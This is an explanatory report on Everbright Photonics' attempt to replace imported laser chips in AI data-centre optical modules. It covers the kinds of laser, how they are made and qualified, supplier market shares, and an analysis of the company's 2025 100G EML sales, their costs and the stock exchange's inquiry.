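# Everbright Photonics (长光华芯) and the replacement of imported laser chips in AI optical modules

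## The company and the laser chips that AI clusters need

Suzhou Everbright Photonics Co., Ltd. (长光华芯, "Everbright") is a Chinese company that designs and makes semiconductor lasers, which are chips, mostly no more than a few millimetres long, that turn electric current into a laser beam. It is based in Suzhou, west of Shanghai, and its shares trade on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. Most of its lasers provide power for machines that cut and weld metal. Since 2025 it has also sold a laser chip that carries data between computers in AI data centres. American and Japanese firms dominate the supply of these data chips, and Everbright wants to replace their chips with its own. The two kinds of laser work on the same principle but have little else in common, so a company that is strong in one can still be new to the other.

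### Optical modules and their lanes

An AI cluster is a large group of processors that work together on one model. Advanced models need thousands of processors, sometimes tens of thousands, according to The Star's *Suzhou builds photonics powerhouse*, a reprint of a China Daily feature from August 2026. Each processor computes its share of the work and then has to exchange results with others before the next step, so a slow link leaves expensive hardware idle. Copper cable works well over very short distances, but it weakens and distorts a signal more as the data rate rises. At 100 gigabits per second on one pair of wires, a plain cable works only up to two or three metres. That is enough inside a rack, but links between racks and across a hall use glass fibre.

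Processors and switches use electrical signals, so each end of the fibre needs a converter called an optical module, a transceiver about the size of a finger that plugs into the front of a server or switch. On the sending side, a signal-processing chip cleans up the incoming bits, and a driver circuit uses them to vary the brightness of laser light. On the receiving side, photodetectors turn the changes in brightness back into current. Module makers mostly buy their laser chips from other companies, though a few make their own.

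A module usually splits its traffic into parallel channels called lanes. An 800G module carries 800 gigabits per second in each direction, normally over eight 100G lanes. A 1.6T module carries twice as much over eight 200G lanes. Each lane uses PAM4 (four-level pulse-amplitude modulation), in which each light pulse has one of four brightness levels, rather than two, and so carries two bits. A 100G lane therefore needs only about 50 billion pulses a second, but the levels are closer together, so noise can blur them more easily.

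A laser that carries data handles a single lane, so chip speeds are best described per lane. The Star reports that Everbright is producing "800G and 1.6T" chips around the clock, but those are the speeds of modules. An "800G chip" is normally a 100G chip for an 800G module, and a "1.6T chip" is normally a 200G chip for a 1.6T module. The chips Everbright sold to module makers in 2025 were mainly 100G.

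### Three kinds of laser

A laser chip's material largely determines the wavelength of its light. Lasers made on gallium arsenide (GaAs) emit from red into the near infrared, and data links use them at about 850 nanometres. Lasers made on indium phosphide (InP) reach longer wavelengths, and data centres usually use them at about 1,310 nanometres. Over a kilometre of glass fibre, light at 850 nanometres loses nearly half its power, while light at 1,310 nanometres loses less than a tenth and its pulses spread very little.

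A **VCSEL** (vertical-cavity surface-emitting laser), the cheap option, is a GaAs chip that emits light from its top face. The data signal switches the laser itself between brightness levels. The light travels through a wide-cored fibre along many paths of slightly different length, so the pulses smear after about 100 metres. VCSELs therefore serve the shortest optical links, such as those from a server to a nearby switch. They are also used outside data centres, in face recognition and in laser ranging systems for cars.

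An **EML** (electro-absorption modulated laser) can send data over longer distances. Switching a laser directly at high speed shifts its wavelength a little, which spreads out the pulses on a long fibre. An EML avoids this by keeping the laser on and using a second section of the same InP chip as a shutter, which absorbs more or less of the light as the voltage across it changes. Typical links run from 500 metres to 2 kilometres, and some reach 10 kilometres. The drawback is that the manufacturer has to make two devices work on one small chip.

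A **CW laser** (continuous-wave laser) is an InP laser that emits steady light and lacks the built-in modulator of an EML. It is used in silicon photonics, in which module makers use optical circuits made on silicon wafers and benefit from mature chip factories. Silicon can guide and modulate light but hardly emits any, so the light has to come from a separate laser. Reaches are similar to those of EMLs, mostly 500 metres to 2 kilometres. The requirements for a CW laser are simpler in that it carries no data, but it needs more power to make up for the light lost in the silicon. Current modules use CW lasers of roughly 50 to 100 milliwatts.

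Because the beam of a CW laser carries no data, a module can split it among several lanes. The beam of an EML already carries one lane's data and cannot serve another. Hence the difference in chip counts:

| Laser | Material | Typical reach | Typical use | Lasers per module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCSEL | GaAs | up to about 100 m | server to nearby switch | one per lane: 8 at 800G |
| EML | InP | 500 m to 2 km, some 10 km | between racks, halls and buildings | one per lane: 8 × 100G at 800G, 8 × 200G at 1.6T |
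| CW laser | InP | mostly 500 m to 2 km | silicon photonics modules | typically one per two lanes: 4 at 800G or 1.6T |

Some 800G designs share one stronger CW laser among four lanes, so each module needs only two. Every link needs a module at each end, so ten thousand 800G links would take 20,000 modules. Those modules would need either 160,000 EMLs or, at one laser for every two lanes, 80,000 CW lasers. A 1.6T module also uses eight EMLs, but each has to run twice as fast, so a supplier that has mastered 100G chips still has to develop 200G ones.

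### Who supplies the chips today

In July 2026, Everbright answered the Shanghai Stock Exchange's questions about its 2025 results in *关于 2025 年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2026). The company writes that Lumentum and Coherent of the United States, Sumitomo Electric of Japan and other firms from the two countries hold more than 80% of the market for high-end chips such as high-speed EMLs and high-power CW lasers. It gives no source or year for the figure and does not define "high-end".

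A more detailed count comes from a competitor. Yuanjie Semiconductor (源杰科技), a laser-chip maker from Shaanxi province, applied in 2026 to list its shares in Hong Kong, and for its prospectus it commissioned a market study from the consultancy CIC. CIC hides the other companies behind letters, but the founding years, home countries and stock exchanges that it gives fit five well-known suppliers. Their shares of 2025 sales to outside customers were:

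| Supplier | All laser chips | Laser chips for modules of 400G and above | CW lasers for silicon photonics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumentum (US) | 16.7% | 33.0% | 11.1% |
| Sumitomo Electric (Japan) | 13.3% | 23.0% | 31.7% |
| Broadcom (US) | 14.5% | 21.5% | 17.6% |
| Mitsubishi Electric (Japan) | 13.4% | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| Coherent (US) | 3.7% | 5.2% | outside the top five |
| Yuanjie (China) | 3.1% | 4.3% | 23.6% |
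| *Size of market* | *19.35 billion yuan* | *8.73 billion yuan* | *1.59 billion yuan* |

The five American and Japanese firms' shares in the middle column add up to about 91%. This neither confirms nor contradicts Everbright's "more than 80%", because the two figures measure different markets. CIC's figure covers EMLs of 100G and above and CW lasers of 50 milliwatts and above, and excludes chips that a company puts into its own modules. That exclusion probably explains why Coherent, which makes both modules and lasers, ranks only fifth. Everbright doesn't state a minimum speed or power for its figure, or say whether it includes chips that companies use in their own modules.

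Subtracting the CW lasers from the middle column leaves roughly the open market for fast EMLs, which was about 7.1 billion yuan in 2025. The five foreign firms held some 95% of it. The foreign share of CW lasers was closer to two thirds, and Yuanjie, a Chinese company, was already the world's second-largest seller of them. Everbright has started with EMLs. Its optical communication chips brought in 37.7 million yuan in 2025, about 0.4% of CIC's 8.73 billion even if all of them belong in that category.

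The choice between EMLs and CW lasers also matters in the longer run. CIC estimates that silicon photonics made up 29% of revenue from data-centre optical links in 2024 and expects 64% in 2030. Yuanjie, which published that forecast while raising money, sells mainly CW lasers to data centres, so the exact number deserves some suspicion. But few in the industry would probably dispute that the share will rise, and Everbright itself describes CW lasers of 200 to 400 milliwatts as a coming growth product.

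### Everbright's path from industrial lasers

Everbright began work in Suzhou in 2012, when China's makers of high-power laser chips lagged far behind foreign ones in output power and yield, the share of chips on a wafer that pass every test. Foreign companies dominated that market, according to The Star. Everbright has therefore already been through one round of import replacement, with chips for industrial lasers.

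Min Dayong, Everbright's chairman and general manager, spent 17 years at an industrial laser company in Wuhan before joining Everbright in August 2017, according to the company's annual report, *2025 年年度报告*. Wang Jun, the vice-chairman, joined the same month. His earlier posts at American laser makers include crystal growth at Spectra-Physics and seven years as technical director of nLIGHT. The finance director, who was also board secretary, left in October 2025. Min signed the 2025 accounts as head of accounting and is listed in the report as board secretary.

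The company went public on 1 April 2022. It sold 33.9 million shares at 80.80 yuan each and raised 2.74 billion yuan (China Daily, *Suzhou laser chip manufacturer gets green light on sci-tech innovation IPO*, 2022). The money was mainly for expanding production of laser chips, devices and modules and for building a research centre. According to Everbright's issue notice (2022), all the shares were new, so the proceeds, less issue costs, went to the company and not to earlier investors. No single shareholder controls the company. At the end of 2025 the largest, an investment partnership, held 18.4%, and a vehicle for the core managers held 13.3%. Everbright's *2025 年年度报告摘要* (annual report summary) also lists the state-owned Changchun Changguang Precision Instrument Group with 6.5% and Hubble, an investment arm of the telecoms company Huawei, with 3.4%.

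Everbright is an integrated device manufacturer (IDM), meaning it designs its chips, grows the crystal layers, processes the wafers, and packages and tests the chips in its own plants. It runs production lines for 2-, 3- and 6-inch wafers. In 2025, however, it partly departed from this model for its optical communication chips. Everbright told the exchange that it had bought semi-finished materials (物料半成品) from outside suppliers and finished them itself.

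It is not obvious how much of Everbright's older expertise carries over to communication lasers. Its core industrial product is the single emitter, a chip with one light-emitting stripe. The flagship version puts out 50 watts from a stripe a third of a millimetre wide, several hundred times the power of the CW lasers in today's modules. It emits at a wavelength in the 900s of nanometres and is made from GaAs. VCSELs use the same material, but EMLs and CW lasers need InP, for which Everbright has a separate platform devoted mainly to optical communication. Industrial customers want the most light for the least money and electricity, while module makers want a modest amount of light that changes cleanly tens of billions of times a second. Everbright itself classifies industrial lasers as "energy photons" and communication lasers as "information photons".

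Everbright's range for optical links now includes VCSELs, EMLs, steady lasers of the type that serve as CW sources, and photodetectors for the receiving side. In the accounts, all of this is still small:

| Product line | 2025 revenue (million yuan) | Share of 2025 revenue | 2024 revenue (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-power single emitters, including modules built from them | 386.2 | 80.9% | 213.5 |
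| High-power bars (rows of emitters on one chip) | 29.3 | 6.1% | 36.8 |
| VCSEL and optical communication chips | 41.2 | 8.6% | 3.6 |
| Other (scrap, equipment, rent, repairs, fees) | 20.8 | 4.3% | 18.7 |
| **Total** | **477.4** | **100%** | **272.6** |

Revenue rose by 75%, or 205 million yuan. Single emitters and their modules account for 173 million of that increase, or 84%, and their customers mostly make industrial and scientific lasers, so the table doesn't support crediting AI with the growth. The company reported a net profit of 21.8 million yuan, but without government grants, investment gains and other items outside its ordinary business, it would have lost 32.9 million.

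Everbright reported VCSELs and optical communication chips as one line, then separated them at the exchange's request. VCSELs earned only 3.5 million yuan, mostly from 3D sensing customers rather than data centres. Optical communication chips, mainly 100G EMLs, had no sales in 2024 but brought in the other 37.7 million yuan, or 7.9% of the company's revenue.

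## Making a laser chip and getting it qualified

Everbright entered the market with the EML, the most difficult of the three lasers to make. An EML requires more manufacturing steps than a CW laser, some with very fine tolerances. Even after a chip works well in the maker's own tests, its first large order may still be a year or two away.

### From wafer to chip

The light in a laser chip comes from crystal layers that the maker grows one on top of another. Huxiu (虎嗅), in the investment-research article *磷化铟比稀土还缺？* (2026), argues that these layers determine most of the chip's performance before any patterning begins. Processor factories, by contrast, build transistors into the surface of a single silicon crystal and compete over how finely they can pattern it.

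The process starts with a wafer of InP, a difficult crystal to grow. InP melts at about 1,060 °C, and keeping the phosphorus from escaping at that temperature takes about 27 atmospheres of pressure. A small temperature fluctuation during growth can flip the crystal's orientation, creating a mirror-image region (a twin) that usually ruins the ingot. As the ingot cools, its rim and centre shrink at different rates, so rows of atoms slip out of line. These defects, called dislocations, carry over into the layers grown on the wafer. Those that reach the light-emitting layers lower the chip's efficiency and can shorten its life. Wafer suppliers count dislocations by etching a sample, which leaves a small pit at each one.

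The next step is epitaxy, in which the maker heats the wafer in an MOCVD reactor and feeds in gases that contain indium, gallium, arsenic and phosphorus. The gases break down at the hot surface, and their atoms settle into the pattern of the crystal below. The full stack is 3 to 5 micrometres high and has between a dozen and several dozen layers. Some of these are quantum wells, layers a few nanometres thick that trap electrons until they give up their energy as light. The thickness of the wells helps to set the wavelength, and Huxiu puts the tolerance at one or two layers of atoms. The maker can catch errors early by shining light on the wafer and mapping the wavelength at which it glows.

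Quantum wells emit a range of wavelengths. To select one, the maker etches a grating, a row of fine ridges, into a layer close to the wells and grows more InP over it. Each ridge reflects very little light, but the reflections from a thousand or so add up if the wavelength λ equals 2nΛ, where n is the chip's effective refractive index and Λ is the spacing of the ridges. With n at about 3.2, a 1,310-nanometre laser needs a spacing of about 205 nanometres, and an error of one nanometre in the spacing shifts the wavelength by 6.4 nanometres. That matters in modules that send four wavelengths, typically 20 nanometres apart, down one fibre. The usual faults are dirt trapped under the new crystal and ridges that lose their shape in the heat of regrowth. Both show up in the spectrum as a wrong wavelength or a second peak beside the main one. A laser with such a grating is called a distributed feedback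 (DFB) laser, and Chinese makers have largely mastered the technology.

The joint between laser and modulator is harder to make, and Huxiu considers it the main obstacle in high-end EMLs. The laser's quantum wells should emit light as efficiently as possible, while the modulator's must let light through at zero voltage and absorb it when the voltage rises. A common solution is to etch away the laser's wells over part of each chip and grow a different set in the gap, aligned to within some tens of nanometres. (Some designs avoid this second growth, usually by compromising on the wells.) Damage or dirt on the etched surface carries over into the new crystal, a poor joint scatters light, and the second growth heats everything already on the wafer. The obvious symptom of these problems is low output power. Bad modulator wells lower the extinction ratio, which is the chip's brightness when the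 modulator lets light through divided by its brightness when the modulator absorbs it. The ratio is given in decibels, with 10 dB meaning ten times as bright.

According to Everbright's half-year report for 2025, the company uses lithography and etching to form a narrow ridge in the stack to guide the light, then deposits the metal, thins the wafer and heats it so that the contacts conduct well. A rough ridge loses light, and a bad contact wastes power as heat and shows up in testing as too high a voltage. In a data chip, the modulator's capacitance also matters because the driver has to charge and discharge it with each change of level. The capacitance limits the bandwidth, the frequency at which the modulator's response has fallen by half, to roughly 1/(2πRC), where R is the resistance of the circuit and C the capacitance. A ridge or metal pad that is too wide raises C and lowers the bandwidth.

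The maker then cleaves the wafer into bars along its crystal planes and coats the fresh edges. The rear coating reflects light back into the laser, and the front coating lets it out. If the front coating reflects too much, the returning light disturbs the laser, which again shows in the spectrum. In high-power lasers, the bigger danger is that an edge absorbs light, heats up and melts. Everbright has spent years on preventing this and says it applies the same protection to communication chips, though the benefit there is probably modest because an EML emits milliwatts rather than watts.

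The half-year report gives a rough idea of how much else carries over from the industrial business. It lists eleven core technologies, four of which apply to communication chips: layer design, MOCVD growth, low-damage etching and edge protection. None of the eleven descriptions mentions a joint between laser and modulator. The list may be incomplete, but a maker of industrial lasers would probably have the most to learn about that joint.

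Testing covers power, spectrum, extinction ratio and bandwidth across the chip's operating temperature range. The American supplier Coherent's data sheet, *56 GBd UNCOOLED FR EML CHIP ON CARRIER* (2022), specifies 20 to 70 °C for a 100G EML without a cooler, so a replacement would have to work across that range, not only at room temperature. In the ageing test, the maker runs chips hot for hundreds or thousands of hours and watches for drift, either a fall in output power or a rise in the current needed to maintain it. Drift indicates defects in the crystal, the joint or the edges that the first measurements missed.

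### A measured example

*Advanced Fabrication of 56 Gbaud Electro-Absorption Modulated Laser (EML) Chips* (Xu, 2025) gives figures for a 100G EML developed in China. The affiliations include Xidian University and a Shijiazhuang institute of the state electronics group CETC, and the abstract does not connect the chip with Everbright. At 56 gigabaud, the chip sends 56 billion pulses a second. With PAM4, that carries 112 gigabits a second, the usual raw rate of a 100G lane.

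The chip put out 10 milliwatts, with an extinction ratio of 10 dB and a bandwidth above 40 GHz. A 56-gigabaud signal alternates at most 28 billion times a second (28 GHz), so the bandwidth leaves a comfortable margin. The chip's figures were for a version mounted on a carrier, whose design was a major part of the work. Conventional designs combine the EML with a separate aluminium nitride base and capacitors, whereas Xu built the resistors, capacitors and solder pads into one piece of silicon to save space and packaging cost.

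The chip also survived 500 hours of ageing, or about three weeks. Qualification programmes for telecom lasers commonly require 2,000 hours or more, so this is a good result for a prototype, but it doesn't prove that the chip would last for years in a data centre.

Laboratories have been able to build working 100G chips for years. *1.3μm SI-BH Electro-Absorption Modulated Laser Operating at 56Gbauds/s* (2018), a paper on Nokia's research site, described an EML that sent 112 gigabits per second with an extinction ratio of 8.4 dB. That was a dynamic ratio, measured while the modulator was switching at full speed. Measurements at steady voltages tend to be higher, so the two chips can't be ranked by the ratios in their papers. The challenge for a newcomer is to make such chips by the hundred thousand at a tolerable cost.

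Everbright's reply to the exchange doesn't give the output power, extinction ratio or bandwidth of its 100G EML. Its customers have presumably seen those figures, but outsiders have to judge the chip by whether customers buy it.

### Yield and cost

A factory spends nearly the same on a wafer whether most of the chips work or hardly any do. If a processed wafer costs C and holds N chips, of which a share y pass, each good chip costs C/(N × y). Suppose a wafer costs 60,000 yuan and holds 10,000 chips. At a yield of 30%, the factory gets 3,000 good chips at 20 yuan each, and at 60% it gets 6,000 at 10 yuan each. Raising the yield another 30 points, to 90%, saves less, bringing the cost down to 6.67 yuan. Packaging and ageing add costs for each chip that do not fall in the same way as the yield rises.

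Yields multiply from step to step, so an extra growth step reduces the overall yield. Seven steps with a 90% yield each give an overall yield of 48%, and an eighth with an 80% yield reduces it to 38%.

Published yields for actual makers are unreliable estimates. *FCC阴影下，中国光芯片的生死竞速*, an October 2026 commentary in TMTPost (钛媒体), puts yields for 100G EMLs at 75 to 85% for foreign makers and about half that for Chinese makers. For 200G EMLs, it gives 40 to 50% in one passage and, "by some counts", 10 to 20% in another. It names no source for these numbers, and makers can count yield in different ways, for example before or after ageing. Chinese makers are plausibly behind. If their yields really were half those of foreign makers, and wafers cost the same to process, their chips would cost about twice as much to make.

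Everbright did not give the exchange a yield figure for its EMLs. It said only that it expects yields to improve after new capacity comes into use, and it warned in its half-year report that difficult new models can cause yields to fluctuate.

### Why 200G is harder, and how the other lasers compare

At 200G per lane, each pulse lasts about 9 picoseconds. The fastest alternation rises from 28 to 56 GHz, so a bandwidth a little above 40 GHz would probably no longer be enough. The designer has to reduce the modulator's capacitance, and the simplest way is to shorten the modulator. But a shorter modulator absorbs less light, so the extinction ratio falls unless the wells absorb more strongly. Wells that do so require new growth recipes, which in turn require another round of trial and error at the joint. According to TMTPost, the process is 2.5 to 3 times as complex as that for a 100G EML.

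A CW laser has a grating but no modulator, so its maker avoids both the joint and the bandwidth problem. According to TMTPost, an EML needs more than twice as many masking steps as a standard CW laser. CW lasers are harder to make at high power. Chips of 70 milliwatts are fairly mature, but far fewer companies can make good ones above 150 milliwatts. To confine the current in high-power chips, makers often bury the light-emitting strip in crystal, which reintroduces a second growth step. The typical faults are damage to the sides of the strip and diffusion of zinc or iron between layers, which cause low output power or drift.

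This probably explains why analysts judge China's position in the two products so differently. In the broker's report *通信光互联行业*, Shi (石, 2026) sees no generation gap between the newest Chinese and foreign CW lasers. Huxiu expects Chinese makers to reach mass production of 200G EMLs only around 2028, and to still be two or three years behind at that point.

In a VCSEL, the maker grows the mirrors as part of the stack, above and below the wells, so there are no cleaved edges to protect, and it can test the chips before cutting up the wafer. But the signal has to switch the laser itself, which limits the speed. The maker must also control the width of the opening that channels current through the chip, because the laser responds slowly if the opening is too wide and gives little light if it is too narrow. At a trade fair in September 2026, another Chinese company, Raysees (瑞识科技), showed a 100G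 VCSEL with a bandwidth of at least 26 GHz, according to Shanghai Securities News (上海证券报), in *直击光博会！芯片、光引擎、设备密集上新*. Raysees described the chip as a sample ready for commercial use, which does not mean that a customer has ordered it.

### Qualification

Everbright's reply to the exchange sets out how a new communication chip gets from sample to volume order:

1. Everbright makes samples to the customer's requirements and runs its own reliability tests.
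2. The module maker measures the samples' performance and then their reliability, at high and low temperatures.
3. The module maker builds the chip into a module and adjusts the other parts to work with it.
4. Cloud companies or telecom operators try the module in their own systems, with long ageing runs and heavy traffic.
5. The module maker orders small batches, and moves to volume after several of them have passed.

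A chip can fail late in this sequence for reasons that have little to do with its data sheet. In the module, nearby electronics heat the chip and lenses reflect some of its light back. Small batches then test whether the factory can make the same chip consistently. Outsiders rarely hear of a failure. They are more likely to see a chip stay "in validation" for years, or to notice that the company has stopped mentioning it.

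The whole process takes about two years, according to TMTPost, but customers need only 2 to 12 months to approve the modules Everbright builds from its industrial lasers. Laser chips for AI optical modules take longer partly because a cloud company has to approve a component it doesn't buy directly.

Once a chip has qualified, the module maker has little reason to replace it. Switching lasers means repeating most of the qualification process, and a cheaper chip saves only a few yuan per lane, while a bad one can put whole modules out of service and leave the module maker responsible. This reluctance to switch makes it hard for Everbright to displace Lumentum or Sumitomo where they are already approved, but it also protects Everbright where its own chip is in use. The best openings come with a new generation of modules, when every supplier has to qualify again, or in a shortage, when the approved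 supplier can't deliver.

### Where each Everbright chip stands

Only the 100G EML has clearly reached the sales stage. Company statements also use the terms "released", "sampling" and "ready for volume production", which don't necessarily mean that a chip is being sold.

| Chip | Announced or in development | With customers for testing | Sold in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100G EML | yes | passed in 2025 | from 2025 |
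| 200G EML | yes | from 2025, still in validation in June 2026 | no sign yet |
| 100G VCSEL | yes, "ready" in mid-2025 | not disclosed | no clear evidence |
| CW lasers, 70 and 100 mW | yes, "ready" in mid-2025 | not disclosed | no clear evidence |
| 200 mW DFB laser | in development in July 2025 | not disclosed | no sign yet |
| 200G VCSEL | in development in 2025 | not disclosed | no sign yet |

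Everbright told investors in July 2025 that its 100G EML had moved from development to production in the first half of that year (Gelonghui (格隆匯), *長光華芯(688048.SH):200G VCSEL 和200mW DFB研發進展良好*). End customers approved the chip the same year, and Everbright was still delivering it in volume in June 2026. Everbright hasn't said which manufacturing steps its suppliers of semi-finished materials had already carried out, so the sales show that customers accept the chip, but not that Everbright can perform every step itself at a good yield. If it later brings those steps in-house, module makers will probably want to repeat some tests, as they usually do when a supplier changes its process.

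Everbright had begun sending out samples of its 200G EML by mid-2025 and said in July that validation was going well. On 16 June 2026 it said the chip was still in customer validation, as National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) reported in *长光华芯：200G EML芯片处于客户验证阶段* (2026). Those eleven months are not alarming if the process takes two years, in which case volume orders might come around mid-2027. In an October 2026 discussion of Everbright and its Chinese rival Source Photonics, TMTPost still described 200G EMLs as being at the sampling stage. If no small-batch orders are reported by the end of 2027, it would be reasonable to suspect a problem with the chip.

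The 100G VCSEL has had more publicity than visible business. Lightwave's *Suzhou Everbright Photonics Co., Ltd* (2025), an entry in the trade magazine's innovation awards, describes an array of 850-nanometre lasers for links of under 100 metres, and a judge called Everbright one of the first companies to bring such a chip to market. The entry gives no bandwidth, power or lifetime. In its half-year report, Everbright then declared the chip ready for volume shipment, along with a 100-milliwatt CW laser and a 70-milliwatt one for modules that use four wavelengths. In an interview for Asia Photonics Expo's *Driving Innovation in Photonics*, Everbright's overseas sales director said that no Chinese manufacturer had publicly released a 70-milliwatt laser of this type before, which does not rule out unannounced ones. The interview mentions no orders.

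Judging by the accounts, any orders were probably small. The optical communication line, excluding the 100G EML, brought in about 2.1 million yuan in 2025, including any revenue from CW lasers, photodetectors, paid samples and some testing work for another company. VCSEL sales, mostly for 3D sensing, were not much higher. Sales could still be larger in 2026, but the chips described as "ready for volume shipment" evidently did not yet have customers waiting to buy them in volume.

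The other chips are further from production. Everbright said in July 2025 that development of a 200-milliwatt DFB laser and a 200G VCSEL was going well. It contracted part of the VCSEL work to Hangzhou Angxin Laser (杭州昂芯激光科技) for 1 million yuan, nearly all of which it booked as a research expense in 2025. That is a small sum for a chip near the limit of VCSEL performance, so it presumably paid for part of the design or process, not a finished product. Everbright's project for the next generation of AI data-centre chips was still at the research stage at the end of 2025, while its other five research projects, on industrial lasers and VCSELs, had all reached pilot production.

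## What the 2025 sales of 100G EML chips show

Everbright's first 100G EMLs brought in 35.6 million yuan in 2025, which was 7.5% of the company's revenue and about 0.5% of the open market for fast EMLs. A single module maker bought all of them. Materials made up 97% of the chips' cost because Everbright bought semi-finished materials from outside suppliers. Its own work on the chips seems to have been mainly testing.

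### What the exchange asked

Everbright's annual report groups VCSELs and optical communication chips into one product line. The line's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 50.3% to 12.8% in a year, and materials rose from 63% to 95.5% of the line's cost. Everbright attributed the lower margin to new products, and the changes in its costs to product mix, capacity building and "production mode". Its explanation didn't mention semi-finished materials.

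In June 2026, the Shanghai Stock Exchange wrote to Everbright asking for separate figures for the two kinds of chip, details of the materials and their suppliers, and an opinion on whether the low margin would last. It also asked Everbright to justify recording the full sale price as revenue and to say whether any customer had told it which suppliers to use. Such questions can help show whether a company is a manufacturer or a middleman, though the exchange did not accuse Everbright of anything.

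The exchange chose the questions Everbright answered here, and Everbright's directors took legal responsibility for the answers. In a product announcement, a company chooses what to disclose and rarely includes costs. Two outside firms also checked the answers. The auditor, Tianheng (天衡), compared contracts, delivery records and payments for 95% of the product line's revenue, and customers confirmed 88% of it in writing. Huatai United (华泰联合证券), the sponsoring bank, sampled purchase contracts, work orders and sales records. Both firms work for Everbright, so they have an interest in the outcome, but a fake sale would be hard to get past all of these checks.

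### One customer, at a discount

In its reply, Everbright identifies the module maker only as "Customer F". Everbright's 2025 revenue from Customer F was 35.6252 million yuan, equal to its revenue from 100G EMLs, so Customer F must have bought all of those chips. Customer F became Everbright's second-largest customer in its first year as a buyer. The annual report lists it as unrelated to Everbright.

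Everbright put the 2025 market price of an imported 100G EML at about $5.50, or 39 yuan, and said it had sold its own for less, but did not disclose how much less. It aimed to enter a leading module maker's supply chain and gain a reference customer that would help attract others. In the same reply, Everbright described a worldwide shortage of fast laser chips and rising prices. It still had to offer a discount, probably because module makers are reluctant to switch suppliers.

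The orders seem to have come in large batches. To check that Everbright had recorded sales in the right year, Tianheng tested 12.2 million yuan of the product line's December revenue, which it gave as 98.67% of the month's total. That implies December sales of about 12.3 million yuan, or 30% of the whole year's. The same calculation for January 2026 gives only 0.3 million yuan. Uneven ordering is a more likely explanation for the drop than Everbright pushing goods onto a customer to improve its annual results, which can produce the same pattern. Customer F had paid its whole year-end balance by 28 June 2026, and Everbright was still delivering the chip in volume that month. With orders this uneven, a single quarter's sales are a poor guide to demand.

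### How much of the chip Everbright made

The 100G EMLs cost Everbright 32.9 million yuan. Materials accounted for 31.9 million of this, labour for 0.17 million, and manufacturing and other costs for 0.87 million. The gross profit was 2.7 million yuan, a margin of 7.54%. None of Everbright's other main products has a similar cost structure:

| Product | Gross margin, 2025 | Materials, share of cost | Labour, manufacturing and other, share of cost |
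|---|---|---|---|
| 100G EMLs | 7.5% | 96.8% | 3.2% |
| VCSELs | 53.6% | 67.2% | 32.8% |
| High-power single emitters, including modules | 31.6% | 51.5% | 48.5% |
| High-power bars | 67.3% | 31.2% | 68.8% |

A company that makes a laser chip from a bare wafer pays for reactor time, lithography, etching and coating, and most of this counts as manufacturing cost. If it buys a partly made chip instead, the price covers the steps the supplier has already done, and that price counts as materials. Materials would therefore make up a very high share of the cost if a supplier had done most of the work.

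Everbright does not say how many of its EMLs began as semi-finished materials, but the table allows a rough estimate. If the chips it made entirely in-house had the same cost structure as its VCSELs, with materials at 67% of the cost, chips based on bought-in goods would have to account for at least 90% of the total cost to bring the average up to 97%. In-house EMLs could have a different cost structure from VCSELs, but probably not different enough to make them a large part of the total.

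The two published versions of Everbright's answer differ on what the company did with the goods. In its own version, Everbright says only that it bought semi-finished materials and organised production with them. The version Tianheng filed adds the phrase 主要为测试工序, "mainly the testing process", to the same sentence. The grammar is loose, but the phrase most naturally means that Everbright's part of the production was mainly testing, which would also explain why labour and manufacturing cost so little. In that case, the suppliers had already grown the crystal layers and made the difficult joint between laser and modulator. Huatai United's version omits the phrase, and none of the three documents explains the difference.

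"Semi-finished materials" could still mean at least two things, both consistent with the published costs. A contract manufacturer may have processed wafers to Everbright's design, in which case Everbright would own the most valuable knowledge and lack only production capacity. Or another laser company may have designed the chips and sold them to Everbright, which then tested and resold them.

The supplier and the country of origin are also undisclosed. If one company supplied most of the goods, it was probably among Everbright's five largest suppliers in 2025, since the fifth-largest received only 15.9 million yuan. The annual report does not name the five, but says none was a related party. If the goods came from abroad, Customer F replaced an imported chip with one that was still largely imported. If they came from another Chinese company, Customer F did replace an imported chip with a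 Chinese one, but that company deserves much of the credit.

Everbright says it bought the goods because it was short of capacity. Its established products were selling well and needed the same core equipment, it says, while building and converting lines for communication chips takes time, and it did not want to miss the market. This is plausible even though its epitaxy reactors ran at only 59% of capacity in 2025, because that figure is an average and equipment for InP could still have been short. But Everbright would also have had to buy the chips if it could not yet make them at an acceptable yield, and its accounts would look the same in either case.

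### Whether the full price counts as revenue

Under Chinese accounting standards, a company that controls goods before selling them is a principal and records the full price as revenue, while one that arranges a sale for someone else is an agent and records only its fee or the difference between what it receives and what it pays the supplier. The classification can greatly change revenue but not gross profit. If Everbright had been an agent and nearly all of its material costs had been payments for the semi-finished goods, its EML revenue would have been about 3.7 million yuan instead of 35.6 million, and the whole company's revenue would have grown about 63% in 2025 instead of 75%.

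Everbright argues that it was a principal. It chose the suppliers and tested their samples before approving them. After the goods arrived, it issued its own work orders, processed the goods further and controlled their quality. It was responsible for returns, claims and after-sales service, and would have borne the loss if a customer had cancelled an order or the chips had gone unsold. It negotiated with the customer independently and set its own prices. It also says that it found the customer itself, through visits, samples and validation, and that no customer in this business named a supplier of materials. If a module maker picks the supplier and agrees the price, the company in between may have little real control.

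The risk of unsold EMLs was probably small, because Everbright makes communication chips to order and had only 200 in stock at year-end, mostly other new products. Responsibility for defects matters more, since a faulty laser can disable a whole module. Tianheng and Huatai United both concluded that Everbright had controlled the goods and that recording the full price was correct. The published figures give no reason to doubt this.

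But the accounting test concerns control, and a company can control goods it did not make. The standard's examples of a principal include a company that obtains goods from a third party and transfers them to a customer. A wholesaler that buys finished chips, holds them at its own risk and sets its own price could pass the test. The reviewers' conclusion therefore determines how much revenue Everbright may report, but it does not show how much of the manufacturing Everbright did.

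### How many chips Everbright sold

Everbright withheld the number of EMLs and their average price, even though the exchange had asked for both. The other figures in the reply set limits. Everbright sold below the import price of about 39 yuan, so revenue of 35.6 million yuan implies at least 0.9 million chips. The whole product line, including VCSELs, sold 2.16 million units, so the number of EMLs cannot be higher than that. (The annual report gives 2.32 million units for the line, and Everbright does not explain the discrepancy.)

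It is possible to make a rough guess within this range. In 2024 the line consisted only of VCSELs, which sold for 4.47 yuan each on average. At the same price, the VCSEL revenue of 2025 would represent about 0.77 million chips, leaving roughly 1.4 million for EMLs and a few other products. All the figures below are estimates:

| | Lower limit | Rough guess | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMLs sold | 0.9 million | 1.4 million | 2.16 million |
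| Average price | 39 yuan | 26 yuan | 16 yuan |
| Discount to import price | none | about a third | nearly 60% |
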